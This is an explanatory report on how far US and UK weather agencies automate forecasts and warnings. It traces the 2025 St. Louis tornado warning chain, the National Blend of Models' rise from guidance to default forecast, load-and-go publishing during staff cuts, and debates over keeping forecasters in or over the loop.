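# Human Review and Full Automation in Public Safety Forecasts and Warnings

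## From computer model to official warning

Public weather agencies use computer models to predict the later state of the atmosphere from observations. A forecaster weighs these predictions against other evidence and publishes the official forecast under the agency's authority. Forecasters call the model output "guidance" because agencies intend it to advise forecasters, not to go directly to the public. A warning is an official message that a dangerous event is happening or expected soon and that people should act. An agency can automate any part of this work, and meteorologists disagree about how much it should automate.

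In the United States, the National Weather Service, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), does most of this work. Its local offices write forecasts and warnings for their own areas, and its national centres cover hazards such as hurricanes and severe thunderstorms. The tornado that hit St. Louis, Missouri, on Friday 16 May 2025 is a useful example because people left time-stamped records at most of the steps. The agency's *NWS Damage Survey for 05/16/25 Tornado Event* (2025) reports that the tornado began at about 2:41 pm in the suburb of Clayton and had peak winds of 152 mph. The survey gives a path of nearly 23 miles, ending in Edwardsville, Illinois, at 3:06 pm, and a toll of five dead and 38 injured.

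### From observations to guidance

The chain begins with observations from surface stations, satellites, radar, and balloons that carry instruments. At 9:11 that morning a forecaster at the Storm Prediction Center, the Weather Service's national office for severe thunderstorms, wrote a short technical note on the storm risk south of St. Louis. The note, *Mesoscale Discussion 0809* (Jewell, 2025), drew on surface maps, satellite imagery, and the morning balloon sounding from Little Rock, which showed ample moisture and almost nothing to keep storms from developing.

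Weather balloons need staff to launch them. In April 2026, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City on an evening when the local office had forecast no chance of any. Dineen (2026), in *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season*, reports that several missed or delayed balloon launches in the region that morning could have contributed to the error, and that staff cuts may have caused them, but cautions that the cause of a single bad forecast is hard to determine. Hurricane records provide somewhat better evidence that more observations improve forecasts. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the National Hurricane Center's track forecasts from 2021 to 2025 were more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings were in effect. They attribute this to extra observations, such as those from reconnaissance aircraft, but did not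 test that explanation.

Next, a computer model carries the observed state of the atmosphere forward in time. A physics-based model divides the globe into small volumes and repeatedly solves the equations of motion, heat and moisture for each. In WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026), Jacob Carley of the Weather Service's modelling centre says one global run takes tens of thousands of processors and about two and a half hours. An AI weather model is a very large statistical model, fitted to decades of past atmospheric states, that predicts the next state from the present one without solving those equations. Once trained, it takes little computing to run. NOAA put its own AI global models into operation in December 2025, and Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that a 16-day forecast takes 40 minutes and 0.3% of the usual computing.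 These figures exclude training. AI models still depend on physics-based systems, which produced most of their training data. NOAA's AI models also use a coarse grid, so they still have trouble with mountain weather, and Carley expects forecasters to fill the gap with local knowledge and finer physics-based models.

An agency can have a forecaster review the output of either an AI model or a physics-based model, or it can publish that output without review. With both kinds of model, people choose the design and data beforehand and decide whether to believe the output afterwards, but nobody steers the model while it runs.

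Raw model output contains recurring errors. A model may forecast temperatures two degrees too high in one valley on every clear night, and software can measure that error over past cases and subtract it. Software can also average the output of many models. The National Blend of Models is a calibrated combination of this kind, and NOAA's *National Blend of Models* presents it as a starting point for the Weather Service's routine forecasts.

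Some corrections deal with timing. The Hurricane Center starts a forecast at 1200 UTC and releases it at 1500, but the 1200 run of the Weather Service's main global model does not finish until about 1600. So software shifts the 0600 run until its six-hour forecast matches the storm's observed position and strength at 1200, and the forecaster works from that adjusted run. People influence such corrections mostly in advance. Before each season, the Center reviews which models to include in its combinations.

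A forecaster then interprets the guidance. In the morning note, Jewell judged it plausible that storms would form by midday, as some guidance showed, but added that the extent of severe weather was still unclear. By 2:08 pm a tornado watch, which announces that conditions favour tornadoes, was in force across the region. Jewell (2025), in *Mesoscale Discussion 0817*, noted a warm front close to St. Louis but placed the greatest near-term tornado risk over southeast Missouri. The St. Louis tornado began 33 minutes later. One case proves little about forecasters in general, but here an expert with good guidance identified the right region and hazard and still could not pick out the city half an hour ahead.

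Forecasters differ in how they use guidance. Morrison's *AI is improving Pittsburgh's tornado forecasting, but its full potential isn't clear* describes Matthew Kramar, a Weather Service officer in Pittsburgh who finishes his own analysis before checking whether an AI model's map agrees. He checks because of what happened in May 2024, when an AI model gave a 3% to 5% chance of tornadoes southwest of the city. Kramar and his colleagues found nothing worrying in the underlying data and thought the model had to be wrong, but three tornadoes followed.

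### Routine forecasts and warnings

The official forecast that most people see is the routine one of temperature, wind and chance of rain for their town over the coming days. Rather than write a forecast for each town, forecasters at each local office of the National Weather Service use the Graphical Forecast Editor to prepare a grid of values covering their area, and other software composes the public products from that grid and distributes them (National Weather Service, 2019). The agency also keeps a national database of guidance, which it describes as a complement to its database of official forecasts. Guidance and forecasts are therefore stored separately, but their values can be the same. A forecaster who starts from a good grid and sees nothing to fix may publish it unchanged, and the software will compose the same text from it whether or not anyone has examined it.

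A forecaster decides within minutes whether to issue a warning for a particular storm. The St. Louis office issued the National Weather Service's *Severe Thunderstorm Warning* (2025) for the city at 2:02 pm, forecasting two-inch hail and 60 mph gusts. Then radar showed rotation over the western suburbs. At 2:34 pm Kimble (2025) issued *Tornado Warning* for a seven-cornered area in the storm's path, effective until 3:15 pm. The warning requested activation of the Emergency Alert System, which interrupts radio and television, and told people to move to an interior room on the lowest floor of a well-built building. It cited radar as its basis and mentioned no model forecast. Eleven minutes later, after radar had confirmed a tornado, Kimble (2025) strengthened the wording to "TAKE COVER NOW!" in *Severe Weather Statement*, which, like the tornado warning, ends with the forecaster's surname.

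Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. Here it was seven minutes, from 2:34 to 2:41, though that may be an overestimate. The Weather Service's list of storm reports includes twisted power poles and a narrow path of damage just west of Clayton at 2:37. If the tornado caused that damage, and if the member of the public who reported it had the time right, the lead time was three minutes. People farther along the path had much longer, up to half an hour in Edwardsville.

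If no forecaster acts on a dangerous storm, no warning is issued. Software fills the grids for routine forecasts, so a forecast exists even when no forecaster acts on it, and it looks like any other and carries the agency's name. This difference is a large part of why automation has gone further in routine forecasts than in warnings, and why it can do so without anyone having chosen it.

### Phones, sirens and shelter

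A warning still has to reach people, and local agencies often relay the Weather Service's text to subscribers' phones. That same afternoon, Washington County 911, southwest of St. Louis, sent *Tornado Warning until 02:30PM* (2025) at 1:51 pm, with Weather Service text describing the storm's position at 1:48. A three-minute gap matters little for a hurricane, but it would have used up nearly half of the seven minutes in Clayton.

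Sirens are also a local matter. CBS News explained after the St. Louis storm that a Weather Service alert triggers them automatically in some towns, while in others somebody has to press a button. St. Louis relied on a button, which nobody pressed during the storm. According to the City of St. Louis's *Mayor Cara Spencer Places CEMA Commissioner on Leave* (2025), the City Emergency Management Agency's staff were at a workshop away from the office where the button was, although they knew storms were likely. The agency's commissioner phoned the Fire Department but gave an ambiguous order to sound the sirens. A procedure drafted in 2021 made the Fire Department primarily responsible for sounding them, but in practice the emergency agency had that role. The mayor correctly called the error "a human failure" in St. Louis Public Radio's *St. Louis tornado siren error was a result of 'human failure'*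 (2025), but that description is a little too simple. The Fire Department's own button did not work when the department tested it the following Tuesday. Unless the storm had broken it, even a clear order might have failed.

In the last step, the people in the path decide whether to take shelter. City of St. Louis' *Outdoor Warning Sirens* explains that the city's sixty sirens are meant for people outdoors. It is therefore hard to know how many of the five deaths they would have prevented. Many residents said afterwards that they had heard no warning. The forecaster had issued the warning by 2:34, but it stopped at a municipal office a few minutes before it would have reached the public.

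### Three degrees of human involvement

With a *human in the loop*, nothing is issued until a person approves it. Without Kimble's decision, for example, there would have been no St. Louis tornado warning to relay. The Hurricane Center describes its own forecasts the same way. WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) reports that the centre's forecasters began using AI models as guidance during the 2025 season. In WFTV's *Artificial intelligence enhances hurricane forecasting, says National Hurricane Center* (2026), the centre's Michael Brennan says human forecasters are still "the ones making the forecast."

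With a *human over the loop*, the system publishes automatically while a person watches and can intervene. For example, a local office might let new guidance flow into its public temperature grid every hour, with the forecaster on shift correcting the grid only when something looks wrong. Such a correction is an override, a person's decision to change or stop what the system would have issued. This arrangement depends on the forecaster noticing errors in time, and there is far more time to catch a wrong temperature forecast for later in the week than a wrong tornado warning.

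*Full automation* means that the system issues the product and no person can intervene before it reaches the public. St. Louis fully automated its sirens after the tornado. City of St. Louis (2026) reports that they now sound whenever the Weather Service issues a tornado warning for the city. Only the delivery is automated, because a forecaster still decides whether to issue the warning. A claim that an agency "keeps humans in the loop" therefore means little unless the agency specifies which step. The drawback of the change is that no second person can question a mistaken warning before the sirens sound. Given what happened in May 2025, the city's choice looks sensible.

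### Measuring forecasts and warnings

Whether people improve on the guidance is partly an arithmetical question. For quantities such as a hurricane's position, the usual measure is skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline forecast:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The Hurricane Center's baseline for storm tracks is a simple model that uses a storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current state of the atmosphere. A forecast's skill is the percentage by which its error is smaller than the baseline's. For the 2025 Atlantic season, the centre's official forecasts 12 hours ahead had a mean error of 20.1 nautical miles, compared with 41.5 for the baseline, which is a skill of 51.6% (Cangialosi and colleagues). At 48 hours the official error had grown to 53.4 nautical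 miles, yet skill had risen to 72%, because the baseline error had grown much faster, to 190.6.

Error and skill can also move in opposite directions from year to year. Five-day forecasts of Atlantic wind speed had a mean error of 20.4 knots in 2025, about 50% above the average for the previous five years. Skill nevertheless rose from 32% to 46%, because the baseline error nearly doubled, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, in a season with an unusually high share of rapidly strengthening storms. The baseline corrects only roughly for how hard storms are to forecast. Over 1990–2009, the track baseline's error explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official error at 24 hours but only 23% at five days, and Cangialosi and colleagues advise against relying on it for a single storm.

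Warnings need other measures, since a tornado either comes or does not. Probability of detection is hits divided by all events. False alarm ratio is false alarms divided by all warnings. Take two imaginary offices that face the same 40 tornadoes and issue at most one warning for each:

| | Cautious office | Eager office |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (warning, tornado) | 30 | 36 |
| Misses (no warning, tornado) | 10 | 4 |
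| False alarms (warning, no tornado) | 45 | 144 |
| Probability of detection | 30/40 = 75% | 36/40 = 90% |
| False alarm ratio | 45/75 = 60% | 144/180 = 80% |

The office that warns more readily detects six more tornadoes but issues 99 more false alarms. Which office does better depends on how much harm a missed tornado does and on how people respond after several false alarms, and neither ratio measures these. An office could detect every tornado by warning all the time. The ratios also leave out lead time and delivery. The St. Louis warning counts as a hit, just as it would have if it had given half an hour's notice and all sixty sirens had sounded.

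## How guidance became the published forecast

Software took over much of the Weather Service's routine forecast in stages over about fifty years. Forecasters built some of those stages themselves, usually for good reasons. They remained responsible for warnings for individual storms throughout.

### Regression equations

The first stage was Model Output Statistics, a method from the 1970s for turning a model's output into a forecast for a particular place. A model of that period could predict the broad flow of air over a region but not the overnight low at one airport. Meteorologists therefore collected the model's past forecasts, paired each with the weather that a station at the airport then recorded, and fitted an equation to the pairs:

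predicted low = a + b₁ × (model temperature) + b₂ × (model wind speed) + …

Statisticians call this fitting regression. It finds the values of a, b₁ and b₂ that minimize the sum of the squared errors over all the past cases. Suppose that for one valley it gives a = −3, b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.4, with temperature in Celsius and wind in metres per second. If the model predicts 10 degrees and a wind of 1 metre per second, the equation gives a low of 6.4 degrees. If the model predicts the same temperature with a wind of 10 metres per second, the equation gives 10 degrees. The lows differ because cold air settles in valleys on calm nights. Any forecaster who had worked there for a few years would know this, but the equation accounts for it using only the past records.

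The method also changed what forecasters received. Someone has to interpret a weather map before it becomes a forecast for a town, but the equation's output is already a number for the town. It is in the form the public will read, so a forecaster can copy it.

In *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (2006), Stuart, Market and colleagues credit a 1977 paper by Snellman with the first description of forecasters' growing reliance on model guidance. Their article grew out of a January 2004 forum in Seattle, where most participants wanted model output to remain guidance and many disliked the idea of a forecast with no human intervention. Some suggested that meteorologists might one day manage an automatic forecast as airline pilots manage an autopilot, taking over at critical moments. That arrangement would need forecasters who can outperform the software on the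 days when it fails. But Stuart and colleagues wrote that forecasters who work mainly from guidance, and concentrate on the mechanics of producing forecasts rather than on learning from past events, do not get much better at forecasting.

### Editing grids

Forecasters' work had changed by the time of the Seattle forum. Until the late 1990s they mostly wrote their forecasts as text, but in the early 2000s local offices began to prepare grids instead. Rudack's *An Historical Overview of NOAA’s National Blend of Models (NBM)* explains that the grid squares were 5 km wide at first and later 2.5 km, which was finer than most models could supply. Offices wrote their own software to load model output into the Graphical Forecast Editor and add the effects of local terrain.

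A gridded forecast contains far more numbers than a written one. Ten quantities at three-hour steps for seven days would take 560 grids, too many for anyone to draw from scratch in a shift. The forecaster has to start from an existing forecast, such as the previous one or a model's, and change what looks wrong. Even so, forecasters sometimes spent up to four hours of a shift refining the grids, according to a 2015 training module by UCAR, a consortium of universities that trains Weather Service staff. Some forecasters had already told Stuart and colleagues that producing graphics and text could leave too little time for analysing the weather.

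The grids also did not fit together, because each of the 122 local offices edited its own area in its own way. On the national map, the temperature or cloud cover could jump at the line between two offices. *An Introduction to the National Blend of Global Models Project* (Gilbert, Myrick and colleagues, 2015) argued that these jumps weakened the confidence of the officials who relied on the forecasts. The National Academy of Public Administration had made a similar complaint in a 2013 review.

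Forecasters in the Milwaukee office had been working on a remedy in which they combined several models into one grid and started from that. A regional team formed in 2008 and spread their methods to other offices in the Central Region, the Weather Service's administrative area for the middle of the country. Rudack reports that the region's forecasts were scoring noticeably better by 2012. Money that Congress appropriated after Hurricane Sandy then paid for a national version. The idea of a common default therefore came from forecasters who wanted a better grid with less labour, which is evidence against the view that the whole history was a management plan to get rid of them.

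### The National Blend of Models

The National Blend went into service on 6 January 2016 with three global models and two sets of statistical guidance as its inputs. By late 2019 it used almost 30 inputs and ran every hour. For many quantities, temperature among them, it works in two steps. First the software estimates how far off each model has recently been, using a running average that it updates daily:

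new bias estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × latest error

For example, suppose the old estimate is that a model runs 2 degrees too warm, its latest forecast was 4 degrees too warm, and w is 0.05. The new estimate is 2.1 degrees, so the software lowers the model's next forecast from 30 degrees to 27.9. It then averages the corrected forecasts, giving more weight to models that have recently made smaller errors at that place and forecast range.

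This procedure needs a reliable record of the actual weather at every grid point, which does not exist for quantities such as visibility. For those quantities, forecasters and researchers chose fixed weights for the models. Manikin and Rudack call those choices "very subjective" in *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)*, a presentation from shortly before an upgrade planned for 21 April 2026.

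A correction based on the past two to four months works poorly when the weather changes suddenly. Manikin and Rudack give the example of the year's first heat wave. If the models ran too cold in late winter and spring, the correction adds a few degrees to a forecast that is already very hot. They also describe a snowstorm in which the Blend's single "best" snowfall figure exceeded the 99th percentile of its own range of possible amounts at 777 of 8,309 observing sites, and a 33-hour forecast for Hurricane Melissa in which the Blend's highest wind was below 40 knots, although hurricane force begins at 64. The Hurricane Center's forecasters issue the official hurricane forecast, so nobody should have planned around that number, and the 2026 upgrade corrected both the snow and the hurricane examples. But all three faults appeared in unusual weather, when people most need the forecast to be right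 and a forecaster has the best chance of seeing that it is wrong.

On ordinary days forecasters had less to add. UCAR found that in the test month of August 2015, the Blend's average temperature and dew point errors were comparable to or smaller than those of the official forecasts up to a week ahead. In *Developing the National Blend of Models for National Weather Service Operations*, Ruth, Myrick and Peroutka also found that the Blend generally beat the official grids, though they scored both against the analysis that the Blend's developers had tuned it to match, which favours the Blend. Early results like these gave managers little reason to defend four hours of editing.

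### The promises of 2015

When Gilbert and colleagues introduced the project in February 2015, they said it was not a way to reduce staff or "a way to remove the human completely from grid editing". Under their plan, the Weather Prediction Center, a national office in Maryland, would oversee the Blend for days 3 to 8, but local offices would keep final responsibility for the whole forecast. UCAR repeated the assurances about staffing and grid editing in its training module, and told forecasters that spending less time on grids would leave them more time to explain the forecast and advise officials.

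There is no reason to doubt that the project's leaders meant this. But the word "completely" left room for a great deal of removal, and neither assurance set a minimum amount of review. *Verification of the National Blend of Models*, a conference abstract on the Blend's first version, still treated the Blend as guidance, separate from the official forecasts that forecasters produced.

The Blend took time to catch on outside the Central Region, and in 2016 the agency formed a team to test it and promote it to forecasters. The Central Region was the first to switch. The National Weather Service's *National Blend of Models in Central Region* (2019) records that on 4 June 2019 the region turned off its own blends and began using the National Blend, twice a day, as the starting point for all its grids for roughly days 3 to 7. The agency hoped forecasters would then give more attention to short-term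 threats and to the officials who use forecasts.

Version 3.1, which the region adopted, was classified as experimental. The National Weather Service removed that classification only with the next version, and even then noted that the Blend did not yet meet every requirement for a fully operational product, including timely transmission to local offices. A large part of the country was therefore starting its official forecasts from the Blend before the agency had formally declared it ready. This was less of a concern because forecasters still edited the grids and the regional blends had been home-made too.

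### The April 2025 agreements

In early 2025 the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce reached the Weather Service, which lost hundreds of people within months. That April the agency made two agreements with its employees' union, the National Weather Service Employees Organization, which described both to its members on 12 April (NWSEO, 2025).

Under one agreement, every office in the contiguous states would load the Blend into its forecast grids as the "initial starting point" for days 0 to 7, using ForecastBuilder, a common set of software tools. Offices kept the right to edit the result and to use their own tools for local effects such as heavy snow downwind of the Great Lakes. NWSEO mentioned no requirement to publish the Blend unedited, and the agreement, as NWSEO described it, did not cover warnings.

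The other agreement dealt with short-staffed offices. An office would first work through a table of standard cutbacks. If those were not enough, neighbouring offices could form a pair or group and cover their combined area with at least six shifts a day between them. NWSEO called this only a temporary measure.

Offices normally tailor their routine forecasts a few times a day. Friedman reported in the *New York Times* that, with the cutbacks under the staffing agreement, they might do so once a day or do a "load-and-go", which means loading the computer output straight into the forecast without adjusting it. According to the union, vacancy rates at local offices could reach 35%.

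Neither agreement alone automated the forecast. But with the Blend already in the grid at the start of the shift, and a short-staffed office allowed to leave it unchanged, the agency could publish a forecast that nobody had edited and possibly nobody had read. A forecaster who reviews the grid and publishes it unchanged is still over the loop, or even in it. If everyone on shift is busy with a thunderstorm and no one looks at the grid, the process is in effect fully automated, though the public sees the same forecast in both cases.

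This is also why nobody outside the agency can say how often offices have used load-and-go. Friedman described only what offices might do, and a count would have to come from the offices' own editing records. The evidence for other cutbacks is firmer. For instance, the Water Education Foundation's *Massive cuts at National Weather Service spark fears about forecast quality* noted in April 2025 that the Sacramento office was reducing the extent and frequency of certain forecasts because it lacked staff.

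Tracing a bad forecast back to its cause is no easier. *Evaluating NWS staffing and operational posture at the end of 2025* (BalancedWx, 2025), a newsletter post by a former Weather Service meteorologist, first cited a flood forecast for the Skagit River in Washington State as a possible sign of strain, because the river had crested more than six feet below the prediction. The author withdrew the example the same evening because the Army Corps of Engineers had acted on the forecast, taking over two dams upstream and holding back enough water to lower the crest by four or five feet. The forecast was probably one of the Weather Service's best of the year.

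### From starting point to forecast

On 28 August 2025 President Trump issued an order cancelling collective bargaining agreements at several agencies, including NOAA, on grounds of national security. Cusick (2025) reports in *NWS union lawsuit challenges contract terminations* that the union sued, calling the order retaliation for its opposition to the staff cuts. If the order stands, the April agreements, in which the union secured the right to edit, may no longer bind the agency.

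The Blend's role kept growing regardless of the status of the agreements. By April 2026, Manikin and Rudack write, it "now serves as the NWS gridded forecast" for days 4 to 7 over the contiguous states, with Alaska soon to follow. The Weather Prediction Center makes "only minor edits", in consultation with local offices. For days 0 to 3, local offices still use the Blend as a starting point and edit it themselves, but the agency intends to pursue a similar national process for those days soon. NOAA's web page on the Blend still describes it as a starting point, which in the contiguous states is now accurate only for days 0 to 3.

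The policy of using the Blend as a default was still in force in 2026 and had gone further than the 2025 agreement. Local offices once had the final say on the forecast for the later part of the week, but now they appear to have only a right to be consulted.

The Weather Prediction Center's *About the Medium Range Forecast*, updated in January 2026, describes a national desk with one forecaster for the contiguous states overnight and one during the day. Each works nine hours, and the grids go out five and a half hours into the shift. The same person also prepares maps of fronts and pressure, sixteen six-hour rainfall forecasts, winter weather outlooks, and a written discussion. At 2.5 km spacing, the contiguous states cover roughly 1.3 million grid squares. One forecaster can notice that the Blend has mishandled a heat wave over Texas and correct it, but could not check every valley. A person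 approves the grids before they go out, so this counts as a human in the loop, but for most places on most days the result is probably very close to load-and-go.

That may be reasonable five days ahead, when even a good local forecaster can add little to the models' output. The case for a similar arrangement on days 0 to 3 is weaker, because local observations and experience matter more as the event approaches.

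Meteorologists are still responsible for issuing warnings, according to *Storm season is here and the National Weather Service is short-handed*, a May 2026 *New York Times* report in the Miami Herald. Ken Graham, the Weather Service's director, issued warnings himself that March as storms crossed the Washington area. With the agency short-staffed, current and former employees feared that sending forecasters to World Cup host cities could delay warnings elsewhere or cause offices to miss them.

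### Staffing in 2026

Reported figures for the staff losses seem inconsistent because they count different things. About 550 people left the Weather Service in 2025 through firings, resignations and early retirements. The administration later allowed it to hire 450, and by December about 80 candidates had accepted final offers, according to CNN figures that BalancedWx repeats.

Hiring then sped up. The *Times* report in the Miami Herald says that the agency had taken on more than 200 meteorologists and hydrologists in the six months to May 2026 and had recently made offers to another 206 people. In early April, though, it still had about 300 fewer meteorologists and hydrologists than in late 2024. This is the most useful recent count because these staff write the forecasts and warnings. In June, Harvey (2026), in *National Weather Service in ‘transition’ as hurricane season begins*, reported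 that the agency was still hiring for hundreds of empty posts while reorganising. In October, EconoTimes' *NOAA Workforce Fell Nearly 20% in 2025 as Strong El Niño Nears* (2026) cited figures from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, for all of NOAA, not just the Weather Service. It added that some forecast offices had lacked 24-hour coverage during 2025.

The Weather Service will take longer to rebuild experience than headcount. Average tenure was 15 years in April 2026, down from more than 25 a decade earlier. New forecasters need months of training, and if they learn the job by reviewing a finished grid, they will get less of the practice that Stuart and colleagues thought essential.

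Some of the 2025 cutbacks are already ending. CBS News' *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches* reports that offices have orders to return to their old schedule. Forecasters outside the agency notice missing balloon data within hours, and they complained about the gaps. An unedited forecast leaves no such gap, so if load-and-go became a habit in some offices during the shortage, there would be little outside pressure to give it up when the new staff arrived.

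### How the drift works

The American case suggests a general mechanism. A default gives forecasters a complete forecast before they do anything, and changing it takes time. If the changes improve scores only slightly on average, managers have trouble justifying the hours. When staff then leave, editing is among the easiest tasks to drop, because the forecast still goes out on schedule. Eventually an untouched grid might mean that a forecaster agreed with it or that nobody looked, and the agency publishes it as official either way.

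The evidence for these steps is uneven. The default is dated and documented, the figure for editing time is plausible, and an agreement allowed offices to stop editing when they were short of staff. The last step, that offices published guidance without looking at it, is an inference from how the system works. Rudack explains that ForecastBuilder can generate the rest of a forecast from either grids that a forecaster has edited or pure model guidance. Editing records would be needed to show how often offices published without looking.

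Staff cuts also cannot be the whole cause, because the Central Region adopted the Blend as its default almost six years before the 2025 agreements. The cuts probably sped up the process and made it harder to reverse.

For days 4 to 7, the change was mostly policy rather than drift. The agency planned a national process, described it to its staff and put a named office in charge. Since at least 2015, its leaders have argued publicly that forecasters should spend less time on grids and more on helping officials decide whether to close schools or order evacuations. Graham is now placing meteorologists in state and local emergency centres for that purpose. Load-and-go, however, began as an emergency measure for understaffed offices, and neither the agency nor the union claimed that it would produce better forecasts. Both routes can give the public the same numbers, but a policy has an author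 who can defend or change it. The report later considers who had the authority to change the load-and-go default.

The two promises of 2015 still hold in a narrow sense. The staff losses came from cuts across the federal government, and nothing suggests that the Blend caused them. People still edit the grids. But with the Blend, the agency could lose hundreds of forecasters and still publish a forecast for every town, which makes the loss look less harmful than it may be.

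### Translated warnings

The Weather Service's translations are a second case, and this one does involve warnings. The agency contracted with an AI service to send emergency alerts in languages other than English. When the contract lapsed in spring 2025, the agency stopped translating storm warnings and other information. According to Friedman, it told the public that the translations were only paused.

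All the conditions for drift were present. The software produces a complete text at once. Checking it requires someone on shift who reads the language, and the check uses up lead time, of which Clayton had at most seven minutes. One would therefore expect some translations to go out unread. When the agency explained the pause, it did not make clear whether a bilingual forecaster had to approve each translation, so on this point the case is not evidence for or against the mechanism.

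The lapse does show that the agency depended on its translation software. Software could fill the grids when forecasters left, but people did not take over the translations when the software became unavailable, at least not on a scale that kept the service going. Residents who relied on the translations lost them when the contract lapsed, while the English warnings continued. That failure was easy to see, but an English-speaking office would find it much harder to notice a mistranslated instruction to take shelter. The people best placed to spot the error would be those in the storm's path.

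## Three views on how much to automate

Load-and-go began as a stopgap, but meteorologists have also argued openly about how much of their work software should do. Some want a person to decide on each warning. Others want the system to publish by itself while people supervise, and a few would let certain products go out without human involvement. They disagree less than it seems, partly because they have different products in mind. Those who insist most firmly on human judgement tend to be talking about hurricanes and severe storms, while those most impatient with it are usually talking about temperature forecasts several days ahead.

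### A person decides each warning

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, who works at the National Hurricane Center, gives a "resounding 'no'" to the question of whether AI will eventually replace human forecasters. He says new tools are arriving faster than at any time in his career and none will ever be perfect, so someone has to learn each one's strengths and weaknesses. AI models and physics-based models also tend to make different errors, and a forecaster who knows both can learn something when they disagree. Because AI models run so fast, the Center may soon have thousands of possible outcomes for a single storm, which someone has to condense into one clear account of the risk. Hogsett argues that without "experts in the loop" to do all this, lives and property would be at greater risk.

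Hurricane Melissa in 2025 shows why this might matter during a real storm. Hogsett says the AI models settled very early on the likely track and strength of Melissa, which was very hard to forecast, but that traditional models did better in other cases. The National Blend greatly underestimated Melissa's strength. A system that publishes forecasts without human review would need a rule that excludes the Blend for hurricanes, and someone would have to think of that rule before the storm.

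This is a good argument for employing experts, but a weaker one for having an expert approve every product. Experts could test the tools before the season, choose the best combination, and then explain an automatically issued forecast to the public. Hogsett does not say that a person must approve each warning, though the Center works that way.

Steve Ramsdale, a principal operational meteorologist at the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, worries that forecasters have too much data to look at. His *Towards a Future Forecast Process* (2024) describes forecasters who recognise the broad weather pattern and then look in detail at whatever they judge most important. This has worked well, but as the data multiply, they can fall back on familiar sources that are not the most valuable. He proposes that machine-learning software search the data first and recommend times, places or tools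 "for final human decision-making". Researchers are working on this with an archive of past severe weather warnings. In the Met Office's *How will AI weather forecasts make maximum impacts for users?*, he rejects releasing AI output first and finding out afterwards how people use it.

Ramsdale's arrangement leaves the decision with a person but gives software a lot of influence over what that person looks at. If the software is trained on warnings that forecasters issued, it may miss the kinds of hazards they missed, and forecasters could pay less attention than they do now to any hazard it doesn't highlight.

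Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's chief AI officer, says in Tech Monitor that interpreting unprecedented events still takes human input. An AI model fitted to past weather has few or no examples of record-breaking weather, so a forecaster's physical understanding should help most there. But forecasters also have little experience of such events, so it is hard to say in advance how much that understanding will help.

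Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022) give the broadest statement of this view in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*. Stuart also led the 2006 article on the Seattle forum. The 2022 article draws on webinars and panel discussions that 18 meteorologists and one cognitive-systems engineer organised in 2019 and 2020. Stuart and colleagues argue that automation is never fully autonomous, because a computer system can direct itself only within limits, and people have to fix it when its model of the world no longer matches reality. They therefore prefer "human plus machine" to "human versus machine", and predict that more computing will require more skilled staff. They accept that some decades from now people may mostly develop algorithms, check results and deal with users, but their consensus is for a "more human-engaged scenario".

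That consensus applies particularly to communication and to helping officials make decisions. The article also predicts that forecasters' control over gridded forecasts will shrink to high-impact events only, so its case for human judgement is mostly about dangerous weather and advice. The people who agree may be right, but their profession is at stake, so their consensus is weaker evidence than a test would be. A system that depends on people to build, check and repair it could still publish its results without their approval.

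Public trust is another argument. The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* (2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults. About 80% said they would be confident making weather-related decisions with physics-based forecasts, compared with about 40% for AI forecasts. About 78% considered physics-based forecasts accurate, compared with 45% for AI. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* gives higher confidence figures, 87.7% and 49.4%, but the gap is nearly the same.

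Dale argues in the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* that better forecasts lose much of their value if people do not trust them enough to act. The Met Office has a lot of trust to lose. After its red warning for extreme heat that June, it found that 96% of people in the area knew of the warning and that 97% of those acted on it. Edward Pope, who led the study, calls the public's attitude to AI forecasts "rational scepticism", and some of the doubt comes from unfamiliarity. About a fifth of respondents did not know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with under 1% for physics-based ones.

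The survey compared two kinds of model, so it does not really test whether people want a forecaster to approve their forecasts. Its trusted category would include a physics-based forecast that nobody had read, and its distrusted category would include an AI forecast that a forecaster had spent an hour improving. A survey comparing reviewed with unreviewed forecasts would be much more useful. Ideally it would also measure what people do, since someone who doubts AI in a questionnaire may still take shelter when their phone sounds an alert.

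### The system publishes and people supervise

The Weather Company, a private forecasting firm in Atlanta, removed human review before publication from its consumer forecasts, which are not official warnings. Rose, Eck and colleagues explain in *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)* that forecasters' edits to the computer guidance had delayed publication by at least two hours. The company decided in late 2012 to eliminate this delay, and in the summer of 2014 it switched its worldwide operation to a design that gave forecasters "0 seconds" to check and tune the guidance before publication.

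To make this possible, the company stored the guidance and the forecasters' changes separately. The guidance was an hourly forecast for the whole world on a 4-km grid, out to 16 days, which software built from many models and updated as new data arrived. Forecasters made their changes by drawing polygons on a map and attaching instructions to them. When a customer requested the forecast for a town, the software took the latest guidance for that point and applied the instructions from any current polygon that contained it. If no polygon covered the town, the software delivered the guidance unchanged.

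A forecaster could attach three kinds of instruction. Filters changed or limited the numbers. Qualifiers added words, such as "scattered frost", without changing the numbers. Blurbs let the senior forecaster write directly to people in an area about something the software could not describe. Forecasters could also change how much weight the system gave each source of precipitation guidance, but the company did not expect them to use this for urgent corrections.

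Rose and colleagues illustrate a filter with a fictional forecaster, Marco, who wants to stop the system from forecasting settled snow along the shore of Lake Superior during the day. He draws a polygon around the shoreline, chooses a filter called "No Accumulation", restricts it to places below 800 feet, and sets it to expire in the evening. The filter cuts the ratio of snow depth to liquid water to a very low value but leaves the temperature and amount of precipitation from the guidance unchanged. It takes effect only when Marco submits his session. If he lets the session time out, customers keep getting the original snowfall forecast.

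Other filters put limits on a number:

published value = min(upper limit, max(lower limit, guidance))

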